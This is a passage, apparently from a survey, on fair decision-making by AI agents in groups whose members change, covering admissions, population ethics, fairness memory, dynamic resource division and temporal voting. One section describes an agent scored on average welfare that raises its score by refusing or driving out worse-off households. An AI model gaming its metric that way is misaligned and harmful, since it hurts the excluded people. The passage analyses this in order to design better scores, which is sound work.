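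A joining fee can sometimes reconcile the two sides. With fifty newcomers, each gains 6. If each could transfer 5 to the incumbents, the incumbents would receive 250 against a loss of 200, and everybody would be better off. If the newcomers' outside welfare were 6, each would gain only 2 and could not cover the 4 needed to offset the incumbents' loss. The fee is therefore also a rough test of whether newcomers gain more than incumbents lose. But welfare is harder to transfer than money, and the applicants with the most to gain from a decent flat may be the ones who cannot pay.

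The method in the second row of the table limits the harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives such methods for AI systems. They maximise total welfare while bounding the harm to individuals or groups, and the paper illustrates them with people's preferences on topics such as kidney allocation and food donations. In the cooperative, capping each incumbent's loss at 1 keeps three-quarters of the possible net gain and halves the loss to incumbents. Somebody still has to choose the cap, and it protects only the people the designer includes in the calculation.

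Incumbents could also decide how many people join without deciding who. Their best argument for having a say is crowding, which a limit on numbers addresses. Crowding doesn't justify picking the applicants who will complain least.

### Admission as a way to raise the score

The agent has the same incentive if its score depends on who the members are. Suppose the board judges it by the average welfare of members. Eighty households have a welfare level of 11. The other twenty, with damp flats or disabilities that the building serves badly, are at 6, so the average is 10. If the twenty move out, the average rises to 11, even though nobody who remains is better off and the twenty may have gone somewhere worse.

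Blackorby and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the average principle, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below the average, as long as no one else is affected. They avoid this by ranking complete histories and counting each person's lifetime welfare, so that killing someone shortens their life but doesn't remove it from the average. Most performance measures for services cover a single period and so have the same problem. Average satisfaction among this month's users rises when a user with below-average satisfaction leaves, if the other users' scores stay the same, just as average welfare in a single period rises when someone below the average dies.

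The agent can influence who joins without the power to expel anyone. It could refuse applicants, answer some requests slowly, or design an application form that people in difficulty fail to complete. For example, an applicant for an empty flat might have a welfare of 2 where she lives now and 7 if she moved in. Admitting her would raise her welfare by 5 without affecting the other members' welfare, but it would reduce the members' average from 10 to 9.97. An agent trained on that average would learn to turn her away, and its score would not include her loss.

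Switching to total welfare stops rewarding the agent for losing members, but rewards it for adding them even when the incumbents lose more than the newcomers gain. If welfare again falls by 0.04 with each newcomer, the group's total peaks at 1,225, with 175 households at 7 each. If the 75 newcomers would have had a welfare of 6 outside the group, they gain 1 each, or 75 in total, while the 100 incumbents lose 3 each, or 300 in total. Subtracting a critical level of 5 from each household's welfare before summing weakens the incentive to grow, but rewards the agent for losing any household below 5.

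A better score would use a list of people that the agent cannot change, made up of everyone who was a member at the start of the period and everyone who applied during it. It would compare each person's actual welfare with an estimate of what they would have had without the group. Admitting the applicant to the empty flat would then add 5, and driving out the twenty households would lower the score if they ended up worse off. Someone other than the agent has to produce the estimates, because the agent could make any admission look beneficial by underestimating the applicant's welfare outside the group. Taking admissions away from an agent whose score depends on them is simpler still, although the agent will always have some influence over who stays in a service that anyone can leave.

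### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that the population paradoxes should change how people build AI systems. Most machine learning systems pursue an objective function, which gives every outcome a definite score. The impossibility theorems seem to show that any such function for the good of a population will violate strong ethical intuitions in some cases. Eckersley concludes that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have uncertain objectives instead.

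A small example shows what is at stake. Compare three populations:

- A has 100 people at 10.
- B has the same 100 people at 10 and another 9,900 at 1.
- C has 10,000 people at 1.1.

B seems no worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, higher total wellbeing and perfect equality. But C also seems worse than A, and denying this leads back to the repugnant conclusion. Any complete and consistent ranking must reject at least one of these three judgements.

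Eckersley proposes two ways for an AI to handle this conflict. It can use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, or it can assign probabilities to several complete rankings. The second approach cannot remove the conflict. Each ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of one-third or more of being broken. For a conflict among n judgements, the bound is 1/n. He ends with two conjectures about how uncertainty in objectives relates to severe unintended consequences.

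Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had already described partial orders for population ethics in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (1996). Their principles rank groups of the same size completely but leave some comparisons between different sizes open. One way to do this is with a range of critical levels, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study in detail in *The structure of critical sets*. If the agent ranks one plan above another only when it is better at every α in the range, then a range from 5 to 7 favours keeping the cooperative at 100. A range from 3 to 6 leaves the choice open because it includes the break-even point of 4.

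*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives a general argument against leaving things unranked. It supposes that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. A coin toss will decide two people's lives. Under the first lottery, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. Under the second, heads makes both artists with slightly improved lives, and tails makes both bankers. Each person has better prospects under the second lottery, with the same chance of a banker's life and an equal chance of a better artist's life. Yet neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first. So either a lottery can be better without having any better outcome, an option can be better for everyone affected without being better overall, or the two lives were comparable after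 all.

Tarsney and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to comparisons between larger and smaller populations. They also describe a reply open to people who think of incomparability as indecision between several complete rankings. These people can accept that the second lottery is better, because it has the greater expected value whichever life ranks higher. This reply suits Eckersley's second version better than his first.

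The second version has its own difficulty, which Greaves and Ord describe in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. If someone who is unsure between theories picks the option with the highest expected value across them, the total view or a critical-level view will determine the choice as populations grow, even if the person thinks that view is probably wrong. This happens because its stakes grow with the number of people. In one of their calculations, present people give up 0.1 per cent of their welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people, so about 1 per cent confidence in the total view is enough to decide in favour of the sacrifice.

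In the cooperative example, the agent's decision depends heavily on the units used to compare the two principles. If we treat the fifty newcomers as people who would otherwise not exist, the total principle favours growth by 200 and the average principle opposes it by 2. An agent with 99 per cent confidence in the average principle would still build the flats, because the expected gain of 2 exceeds the expected loss of 1.98. If a one-point change in the average instead counts as much as one point for each of the 100 incumbents, the stakes are 200 on each side, and the agent would need more than 50 per cent confidence in the total principle to build. Greaves and Ord discuss several ways to put theories on a common scale, and they concede that it is not unreasonable to reject the expected-value method because of such results.

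Other writers have drawn different lessons from these difficulties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against making humanity's combined preferences the target, partly because no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial AI would have an incentive to do so. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, includes Eckersley's and Arrhenius's results in a larger argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The theorems do little to support that argument, because they apply as much to a human board ranking populations as to a machine, and they don't bear on whether a machine will obey.

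Eckersley's argument has less force for most admission decisions than its title suggests, because the people exist either way and the three principles agree once the agent counts them all. When the decision affects who is born, his remedy doesn't settle what the agent should do with two options it cannot rank. If it does nothing, the cooperative stays at 100, as the incumbents wanted. Asking the members gives the same result, because the members are the incumbents. Eckersley warns in a footnote that pooling the preferences of people who exist now risks a "dictatorship of the present".

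## Allocating a resource as people arrive and leave

Once a household has joined, the agent has to decide when to serve it. Suppose the cooperative employs a handyman who makes 300 visits a year, and on most days several households want a visit. Whether it is fair to send him to flat 12 today depends on when he was last there and how long each household has been waiting.

The agent therefore needs a fairness memory, a record of past benefits that it consults when deciding who is next. Standard reinforcement learning has no such record, because it trains a system to choose each action from the present situation alone. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two plans for shipping 80,000 vaccine doses. One plan sends country A 20,000 a month for two months and then does the same for country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month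 for four months. Each country gets 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, people in B wait two months longer for their first dose.

### Adding up over people or over time

Alamdari and colleagues use a multi-stakeholder Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a separate reward function for each of the n people affected. To judge a history of decisions, the designer adds three functions. A status function lists how well each person has done so far. A filter sets when to check, such as every month or after every million doses. An aggregation function combines the lists from those times into one score.

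It matters whether the agent aggregates over people or over dates first. Suppose flats A and B share four visits. If the visits go A, B, A, B, the running totals are 1–0, 1–1, 2–1 and 2–2. If they go A, B, B, A, the totals are 1–0, 1–1, 1–2 and 2–2. An agent that aggregates over people first scores the gap between the flats on each date, then adds up the scores. It rates the two schedules equally because each has a gap of 1 on two dates.

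Aggregating over time first means adding up how far each flat was above or below the average. Under A, B, A, B, flat A is half a visit above the average twice and never below it. Under A, B, B, A, each flat is above it once and below it once, so the second order is fairer.

*Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) aggregates envy over people first, then over time. It finds the largest envy in each round, meaning the most by which anyone prefers another person's items to their own, and adds these figures over all rounds. This suits a learning algorithm because each step gives one number that can serve as a reward, but that number doesn't show who was behind. The sum is at least as large as any one person's accumulated envy and at most n times the largest accumulated envy, where n is the number of people. A low sum therefore means that nobody accumulated much envy,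 but a high one could mean that the same person lost out every time or that a hundred people took turns.

Aggregating over time first has a different weakness when group members come and go. It lets later gains make up for earlier losses, but a household that moves out too soon never receives those gains.

Klassen and colleagues also suggest multiplying every person's status on every date, as if each person were a different person on each date. In a changing group, one newcomer with no visits yet could reduce the whole score to zero. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by adding 1 to every total. But both papers fix the group of people at the start, so a designer still has to decide what to record for someone who joins later.

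Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is sufficient for a status function only if the status list has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work out the current one by reading the history. A record of whose turn is next in a fixed rotation meets both conditions, but a total that can grow without limit does not. For short runs, a program can store the totals.

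One test of the FairQCM algorithm used a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter only some of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. FairQCM generates extra training examples from each real step by calculating what would have happened if the past totals had been different. It learned fairer policies than either an algorithm that stored the same totals without the extra examples or one that had to learn what to remember. It also performed best in a simulation of bank lending to two groups.

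### Letting the past fade

Over longer periods, growing totals become a problem for learning. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person receives in round t, Zₜ is their remembered total, and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the agent has no memory, and with γ = 1 it has perfect recall. In between, a benefit from k rounds ago counts for γᵏ of its original value. (This discount applies to the past and is separate from any discount on future welfare.)

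If nobody can receive more than u_max in a round, the remembered total cannot exceed u_max(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals u_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and u_max = 1, the limit is 10, however long the agent runs. A benefit loses half its weight after about 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after about 69 at γ = 0.99.

One of their examples shows how an agent that doesn't remember past allocations can keep favouring the same person. Every day Alice and Bob share a cake and a doughnut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. An agent that maximises the smaller benefit gives Alice the doughnut and Bob the cake, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. It does the same every day, so after ten days Alice has a total benefit of 5 and Bob has 3.

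In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning program gave two items per step to ten people, two of whom consistently valued the items highly. They trained it for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran each version ten times. The program without memory left large inequalities throughout. With perfect recall, the program did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than the program without memory. Fading memories worked at every length. The best γ depended on the goal. A γ of 0.9 was enough when the program maximised the product of people's totals, but the program needed 0.99 when it maximised the lowest total.

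These results give designers a reason to use a fading memory when they train a system to allocate. That reason doesn't apply to a hand-written rule that always serves whoever has the lowest total, because it requires no training and works with totals of any size. The results also don't show that forgetting is fairer. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people forgive old unfairness as time passes, but all ten people in their experiments were present from start to finish, so the experiments did not test what happens to a newcomer.

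### What Alice owes Bob

In another example from Kumar and Yeoh, an agent has one unit to give out each round. Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives all ten units, and then Bob joins. If the agent has perfect recall and serves whoever has the lower total, it gives Bob everything for the next ten rounds.

With γ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total when Bob arrives is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 6.5. It then shrinks while Bob's grows. Alice still leads 4.3 to 3.4 after four rounds, but Bob leads 4.1 to 3.8 after five. They take turns from then on, and Alice keeps a lifetime lead of about five units.

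The table shows how many units in a row Bob receives under different rules.

| Rule | Alice alone for 10 rounds | Alice alone for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall (γ = 1) | 10 | 1,000 |
| γ = 0.99 | 10 | 69 |
| γ = 0.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Count only shared rounds | 1 at most | 1 at most |

A fading memory limits how long Alice has to wait, because her remembered total stops growing. Even if she had been alone forever before Bob arrived, he would catch up once her total had halved.

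Perfect recall works badly in an open class. Suppose all 100 households in the cooperative start with no visits, and the agent always sends the handyman to the household with the lowest lifetime total. Each year, five households leave and five newcomers start from zero. After ten years everyone has had about 24 visits, and that year's five newcomers have used 120 of the year's 300 visits to catch up. In the long run, every household gets the same total of about 60 visits, but it gets them all soon after moving in and none after that, even if a pipe bursts in its tenth year.

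Kumar and Yeoh think perfect recall may be unfair to Alice, because she received her units while Bob was absent. Whether it is unfair depends on what would have happened to the units if she hadn't received them. A handyman's day is lost if nobody uses it, so Alice took nothing from Bob by using it. But if she drew money from a repair fund, that money would otherwise still have been there when Bob arrived.

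For benefits that can't be stored, the agent could count only the rounds in which both people were present. *Sequential Online Chore Division for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Formation* (2021) offers a precedent. It divides a chore among vehicles that travel together for part of their journeys, and calculates each vehicle's fair share separately for each stretch of its stay. One version counts only the vehicles already there when that vehicle arrived, and another counts all vehicles whose stays overlapped with its stay.

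With three people, comparing each pair only over the rounds they shared can produce a cycle. Suppose Alice gets three visits and Bob none before Carol joins, and then Bob gets two visits and Carol gets one. Alice leads Bob by 3 to 2, Bob leads Carol by 2 to 1, and Carol leads Alice by 1 to 0, since Alice has had no visits since Carol joined. Everyone is behind somebody, so the rule does not determine who is next.

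The agent can avoid this by keeping one total per person and starting each newcomer at the current members' average. Carol would start at 1.5, between Bob's 0 and Alice's 3. But this creates a loophole, because before Carol came, Alice could have left and rejoined at Bob's 0. Online services where anyone can quickly open a new account are especially exposed. To close the loophole, the agent would have to recognise returning members and restore their old totals.

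Neither method is right for a stored fund. Suppose a fund of 20 is meant to provide one unit a round for twenty rounds, and Alice draws 15 in the ten rounds before Bob arrives. If the agent ignores those rounds and splits the remaining 5 equally, Bob gets 2.5. He would have got 5 if Alice had drawn only one unit a round. Here Alice does owe the 5 units she drew beyond her allowance.

### Shares that nobody can take back

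Members hold some benefits for a long time, such as a storage room or computing capacity committed to a long project. Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *No Agent Left Behind*, study members who arrive one at a time and keep whatever they receive. The allocator can increase a member's share later but never reduce it. It knows from the start how many members will arrive, and each member needs several resources in fixed proportions, such as two processors for every unit of memory.

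They would like a method to have four properties:

- Sharing incentives: everyone does at least as well as with 1/n of every resource.
- Envy-freeness: nobody present prefers another member's share.
- Strategyproofness: nobody gains by misreporting what they need.
- Dynamic Pareto optimality: when k members have arrived, no other way of dividing k/n of each resource among them is better for one and worse for none.

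Envy-freeness and dynamic Pareto optimality conflict once there are three members and two resources. Suppose member 1 needs nine times as large a fraction of the processors as of the memory, and member 2 needs the reverse. When both are present, dynamic Pareto optimality requires them to use at least two-thirds of the processors or two-thirds of the memory. At least one of them must then have three-fifths or more of the resource they mainly need, because otherwise the use of either resource would be below 3/5 + 1/9 × 3/5 = 2/3. Suppose member 1 has at least three-fifths of the processors. If member 3 arrives with the same needs as member 1, at most two-fifths of the processors are left, so member 3 envies member 1.

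Dropping either property altogether allows poor methods, such as giving everyone exactly 1/n on arrival and leaving the rest idle, or giving all the spare capacity to whoever came first. Kash and colleagues instead weaken one property at a time.

The first method, Dynamic DRF, lets a newcomer envy an earlier member who has received nothing since the newcomer arrived. When the kth of n members arrives, it gives more to the members with the smallest shares until k/n of some resource has been allocated in total. In an example with three members, the first gets 1/3 of the resource they mainly need. When the second arrives, each of the two has their share of their main resource raised to 4/9. When the third arrives, they get only 1/3 of theirs.

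The other method, Cautious LP, keeps envy-freeness but holds more in reserve. It gives out only as much as will still allow an envy-free division later, whatever future members need. Kash and colleagues prove that the method can ensure this by checking only the cases in which all future members have the same needs as one of the present members, rather than endless possibilities.

In tests on job records from a Google computing cluster, with 20 and 100 members, Dynamic DRF and Cautious LP produced almost the same total benefit. Dynamic DRF gave the worst-off member more in the early steps, while Cautious LP gave the worst-off member more later, ending close to the best possible result. A designer who picks one of these methods is therefore choosing whether to favor early or late arrivals, even though neither method includes dates.

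Both methods also require knowing n, the number of people who will share the resource. A university can count the professors who will share a cluster, but a housing cooperative doesn't know how many households will join in the future.

### How many shares to disturb

An agent that may cut existing shares does not need to know n. If it divided everything equally again at each arrival, every existing member would lose something each time. Moving people's belongings or interrupting their computing jobs is disruptive, and Google's cluster manager, Borg, lets operators limit the number of interruptions an update may cause.

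Vardi, Psomas and Friedman (2022), in *Dynamic Fair Resource Division*, calculate how fairly an agent can divide a single uniform resource if it may reduce only a few shares each time someone arrives. They define the fairness ratio as the smallest share divided by an equal share, and measure fairness by the ratio's lowest value over time.

Suppose three members arrive one at a time, and the agent may cut only one existing share per arrival. If it splits the resource equally between the first two, it can then halve one of those shares for the third, who gets 1/4 of the resource, or 3/4 of an equal share. It can leave more for the third by giving the first two slightly unequal shares of 4/7 and 3/7. When the third arrives, it splits the 4/7 in half, and the shares become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The fairness ratio is then 6/7 with either two or three members.

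The best method in general is simple. When the tth member arrives, the agent gives them σ/t, where σ is the target ratio, and cuts the d largest shares to the same size. With many members, the newest d + 1 shares are σ/t, the next d + 1 are σ/(t − 1), and so on back to the shares it set when there were only td/(d + 1) members. These add up to about σ(d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d), which cannot exceed 1, so the highest ratio it can guarantee for any number of members is:

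σ = 1 / [(d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d)]

| Shares the agent may cut | Smallest share, compared with an equal one |
|---|---|
| Five at every arrival | 91% |
| Two at every arrival | 82% |
| One at every arrival | 72% |
| One at every second arrival | 61% |
| One at every third arrival | 54% |
| None, with up to 100 members | 19% |

Cutting one share per arrival achieves most of the fairness that is possible. In a large group, the biggest share is about twice the smallest, and members take turns giving something up because the agent always cuts the largest shares. Without any cuts, the first of 100 members keeps a hundred times as much as the last. Fairness falls slowly as cuts become rarer, and one cut in every 20,000 arrivals still leaves everyone with about a tenth of an equal share.

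The guarantees are much weaker when members want different parts of the resource. In *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations*, Li, Li and Li (2018) let the agent take from one existing member per arrival. Their method guarantees each of n members at least 1/(2(3 + ln n)) of a proportional share, as that member values it, or about a fifteenth of a proportional share when there are 100 members. If every newcomer wants only what the first member holds, any method that gives out some of the resource can produce severe envy, with one member valuing another's share at roughly n/log n times their own. If the agent can't take anything back, it can't guarantee each member any fraction of a proportional share, because the second member may want only what the first already has.

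The calculation is also harder when there are several resources to allocate. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017) shows that the general problem is NP-hard even if the agent knows all the demands in advance, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### When members leave

Departures are easier to handle, because the agent has a share to give out and doesn't have to cut anyone else's. Vardi and colleagues prove that the agent can always divide a leaver's share so that the remaining shares are the same sizes as if the leaver had never come. The guarantees in the table therefore hold for any sequence of arrivals and departures. Departures don't raise the guarantees, because the agent can't count on anyone leaving. Li and colleagues keep their guarantees by leaving the departed member's share unused, which is simple but wasteful.

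If shares are irrevocable, Kash and colleagues would distribute whatever a departing member frees up in the same way as new capacity. They warn that members who leave and come back "immediately lead to daunting impossibilities". Alice's loophole raised the same difficulty.

*The Fairness Fair* (2023) leaves open whether an earlier unfair division should affect how the leaver's share is divided. In the cooperative, the answer depends on whether the agent keeps its fairness memory by flat or by household. Suppose a household had eight repair visits in its last year, while the others had three each. If the record stays with the flat, the next household could wait more than a year and a half for a visit because of repairs it may never have wanted. If the record leaves with the old household, the new one needs a starting total. Visits that improved the flat itself, such as replacing a boiler,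 are an exception because the new household also benefits from them.

A change in membership can make a division so unfair that the agent has to move items between the remaining members. *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (2026) studies how to reach a fair division while changing the owners of as few items as possible. Its requirements cover only the final division and the number of items moved, so they don't protect anyone who does badly before the reallocation is finished.

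### Forecasting what will arrive

The agent may also be uncertain about what it will have to give out. For example, a food bank receives donations one at a time and has to pass each on before seeing the next. Researchers often use a fairness standard called envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that nobody would prefer another person's pile if some single item were removed from it.

*Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (Neoh, Peters and Teh, 2025) examines how much the agent needs to know when it allocates items to a fixed group of people and cannot take them back. Without information about future items, it cannot guarantee any fraction of EF1 to two people whose tastes differ. If it knows each person's total value for all the items, it can achieve EF1 for two people, but it cannot guarantee any fraction of EF1 for three or more.

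Better forecasts help more. If the agent knows how often each value will occur for each person, but not in what order, it can match any guarantee about a person's own share that is possible when all the items are known in advance. For example, it can guarantee each person slightly over three-quarters of what they could secure by dividing the items into n piles and taking the worst one. If everyone agrees on each item's value, as with the handyman's visits, the agent can achieve EF1 without a forecast.

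People may want an allocation to be fair throughout, not just at the end. *Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) shows that with two people, an agent that knows the whole future can achieve EF1 both on each day and over all days so far. With three or more, EF1 over all days so far is sometimes impossible, even with that knowledge. *Two Fish with One Net* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2026) proves that the agent can still keep envy after every arrival below a limit that depends only on the number of people, so envy doesn't have to keep growing as more items arrive.

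Real forecasts contain errors. *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026) has the agent plan a division from a forecast, reserve a quota of each type of item for each person, and fill the quotas as items arrive. If the forecast is accurate, the final division matches the plan, and fairness declines gradually as the error grows. *Online Fair Division* (2026) instead forecasts only each person's most valuable item. When these forecasts are right, everyone gets at least half of a proportional share, allowing for one extra item. When they are arbitrarily wrong, the guarantee with 100 people and 1,000 items drops to around a thousandth of a proportional share.

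Being able to revise past decisions can partly make up for not having a forecast. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) reports that He et al. (2019) showed an agent with no forecast cannot maintain EF1 unless it reallocates past items. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (2026) allows a milder revision that makes nobody worse off. *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (2026) reports that Huang and Teh use forecasts of each person's ranked values in that setting, and that the loss from a bad forecast is at most its total error.

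These papers are mostly about forecasting items for a fixed group, whereas the cooperative's agent is mainly unsure who will join. For a resource such as storage space, the agent doesn't need to predict who will join if members agree when they join that it may cut their shares later. It can guarantee everyone 72 per cent of an equal share, however many households join, by cutting one member's share at each arrival.

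## Votes and spokesmen for members who have not yet joined

An agent can divide a handyman's visits among households, but some decisions give everyone the same outcome. The cooperative can paint its stairwell only one colour, and its courtyard can be a playground or a car park but not both. If members keep disagreeing about such decisions, the agent can still be fair by letting different members win at different times.

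*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that under majority voting, if the same 51 per cent of voters agree in every round, they win every decision and the other 49 per cent win none.

### Counting past wins

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) proposes voting rules that give more weight to people who have won less often. In each round, every voter approves one or more options. Under one of the simplest rules, a voter's weight is 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of earlier rounds in which an option they approved won. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins.

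*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) illustrates the rule with eight friends who go out to dinner every weekend. Five always want pizza and three always want curry. Pizza wins the first dinner by 5 to 3. Each pizza lover's weight then falls to 1/2, so curry wins the second dinner by 3 to 2.5. After eight dinners the friends have had pizza five times and curry three times. This is an example of temporal proportionality, which means that a group of voters gets its way roughly in proportion to its size over a series of decisions.

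A majority vote can also fail a member who belongs to no minority. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' proof allows a case in which 201 people take 100 yes-or-no votes. In every vote, the same member approves only "yes", two others approve only "no", and the remaining 198 approve both, so "no" wins by 200 to 199. If two new people object each time, that member loses all 100 votes, although nobody has opposed them more than once.

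Lackner tested eight rules against three requirements. A rule should be proportional when preferences never change, unanimous decisions should not affect later ones, and there should be a limit on how many votes in a row anyone can lose. The 1/(1 + w) rule fails the last two. For example, if the eight friends start with a dinner everybody wants, pizza wins the next two dinners instead of one, because the extra win on everyone's record shrinks the difference between their weights. Someone who controls the agenda could exploit this by adding votes on which everyone agrees.

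Only a rule called Perpetual Consensus met all three requirements. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each vote, but the winners also lose a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. If five of eight friends love pizza and three love curry, each pizza lover loses 8/5 after a pizza dinner, and each curry lover loses 8/3 after a curry dinner. Anyone whose weight falls to zero or below has no influence until it rises above zero again. After five pizza dinners and three curry dinners, all eight friends are back at 1.

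Its limit on losing streaks is weak in large groups. Lackner proved that with n voters, nobody loses (n² + 3n)/4 votes in a row, which is 22 for eight friends and 2,575 for 100 households. If the cooperative held twenty votes a year, a household could lose every vote for more than a century without violating the guarantee. Lackner left open whether a stronger guarantee is possible.

### What proportionality guarantees, and what it costs

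Real voters change their minds, and the same people do not always agree with each other. The usual requirement for such cases is proportional justified representation (PJR), which Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, state for approval votes as follows. A group S agrees in a round if there is an option that all its members approve. It is represented in a round if at least one member approves the winner. If there are n voters and S agrees in k rounds, then S must be represented in at least

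⌊k|S|/n⌋

rounds, where |S| is the size of the group and the brackets mean rounding down. A quarter of the voters who agree in twelve rounds must therefore be represented in at least three.

Those three wins may go to three different people, so PJR guarantees little to any one member of the group. Extended justified representation (EJR) is stronger and guarantees that at least one member gets three wins. Under the weaker justified representation (JR), a group that is owed anything is guaranteed only one round in which it is represented.

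Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, report that the Perpetual Phragmén rule satisfies PJR without knowledge of future votes. It treats each decision as a load of 1 that a set of the winner's supporters must carry, and it picks the option whose supporters would have the lightest average load. The rule rewards free-riding. Suppose three friends want the same option today and three different options tomorrow. If they vote honestly, each carries a load of 1/3 and a tie-break decides tomorrow's winner. If one of them pretends to dislike today's option, it still wins, the other two carry 1/2 each, and that friend's choice wins tomorrow.

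Taking turns avoids that problem. Borodin and Lueger show that if voters take turns deciding, nobody gains by lying, and the result falls short of PJR by at most a constant number of rounds, however long the series lasts.

Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, found two requirements stronger than EJR that some sequence of decisions always meets. They also found that an alternative requirement can be impossible to meet. It bases a group's claim on the total number of rounds, even if the group agrees in only one of them.

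The example has twelve voters and six rounds. In the first round, the voters form three blocs of four that want different things. In the other five rounds, all twelve want different things, so only one voter can win each round. Any two members of a bloc make up a sixth of the voters, so the alternative would require at least one of them to win at least one of the six rounds. Only one bloc can win the first round. At least three members of each losing bloc must then win later, which takes six rounds, but only five are left.

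Hazon and colleagues studied voters who rank the options. A ranking doesn't show where a voter's acceptable options end, so they looked for decisions that would be proportional wherever one drew that line. If the line can differ between voters and between rounds, no rule can guarantee even JR, though taking turns comes as close to PJR as any rule can.

Proportionality can also lower total satisfaction. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures this by comparing the highest possible total of wins across all voters with the highest total that meets a given requirement. The worst cases resemble a building in which ten of the 100 households always want the same thing, and each of the other ninety wants something nobody else wants. Each vote satisfies ten households if it follows the ten, but only one if it follows anyone else.

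| Requirement | Total wins in 100 votes | Total wins in 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| JR | 190 | 9,190 |
| PJR | 190 | 1,900 |

JR requires the agent to satisfy each of the ninety households only once, so it reduces total satisfaction by a smaller proportion as the number of votes grows. Teh proves that with n voters and ℓ votes, where ℓ is at least n, the highest possible total without JR is at most ℓ/(ℓ − n + 2√n − 1) times the highest total under JR. This limit is about 5.3 for 100 votes and 1.09 for 1,000. PJR gives each of these households one win in every hundred votes, so in this example the ratio stays at about 5.3. But the lost satisfaction is a weak argument against proportionality, because the higher total comes from ignoring ninety households.

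### Newcomers without a voting record

Nearly all of this work assumes that the same people vote in every round. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) builds its general framework on a fixed set of voters and mentions only a few models in which voters arrive over time. Lackner also assumes a fixed set of voters, and ends by asking what weight to give people who join late or skip some votes. Lackner writes that newcomers should get the same guarantees as everyone else, but that people who abstain should not gain an unfair advantage.

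Suppose four more curry lovers join the eight friends after the eighth dinner. Seven of the twelve now want curry, so a proportional rule would choose curry for seven of the next twelve dinners. The group could start the newcomers' record at zero or count the eight dinners they missed as losses.

| Rule | Newcomers' record | Curry dinners before the next pizza | Curry dinners out of the next 12 |
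|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + w) | Starts at zero | 7 | 10 |
| 1/(1 + w) | Missed dinners count as losses | 7 | 10 |
| Perpetual Consensus | Starts at zero | 1 | 7 |
| Perpetual Consensus | Missed dinners count as losses | 4 | 8 |

The choice makes no difference under the 1/(1 + w) rule, which counts only wins. A newcomer with no wins has a weight of 1, the same as someone who attended all eight dinners and lost every time. The pizza lovers have five wins each, so their weights are 1/6. The problem gets worse the longer the group has been meeting before newcomers join. If the four had joined after the eightieth dinner, the friends would have eaten curry 61 times in a row.

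Under Perpetual Consensus, a newcomer who starts from zero gets a weight of 1, which is always the average because each vote adds as much weight in total as it takes away. If missed dinners count as losses instead, each newcomer gets a weight of 9. After eighty missed dinners, the weight would be 81, and the friends would eat curry 33 times in a row.

Starting newcomers at the average weight is therefore the better choice, as it was with the handyman's visits, because a decision about where to eat in March takes nothing away from someone who joins in June. It also has the same loophole, since a member whose weight is below 1 could leave and rejoin at 1. But newcomers would have a real complaint about missing a vote with lasting effects, for example if the pizza lovers had used their early wins to sign a ten-year contract with a pizzeria.

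The PJR formula needs a similar correction because it uses a single number of voters, n. One way to correct it is to add up a group's fraction of the voters in each round. The curry lovers were three of the eight voters for the first eight dinners and seven of the twelve voters for the next twelve, so they would have a claim to 3 + 7 = 10 of the twenty dinners.

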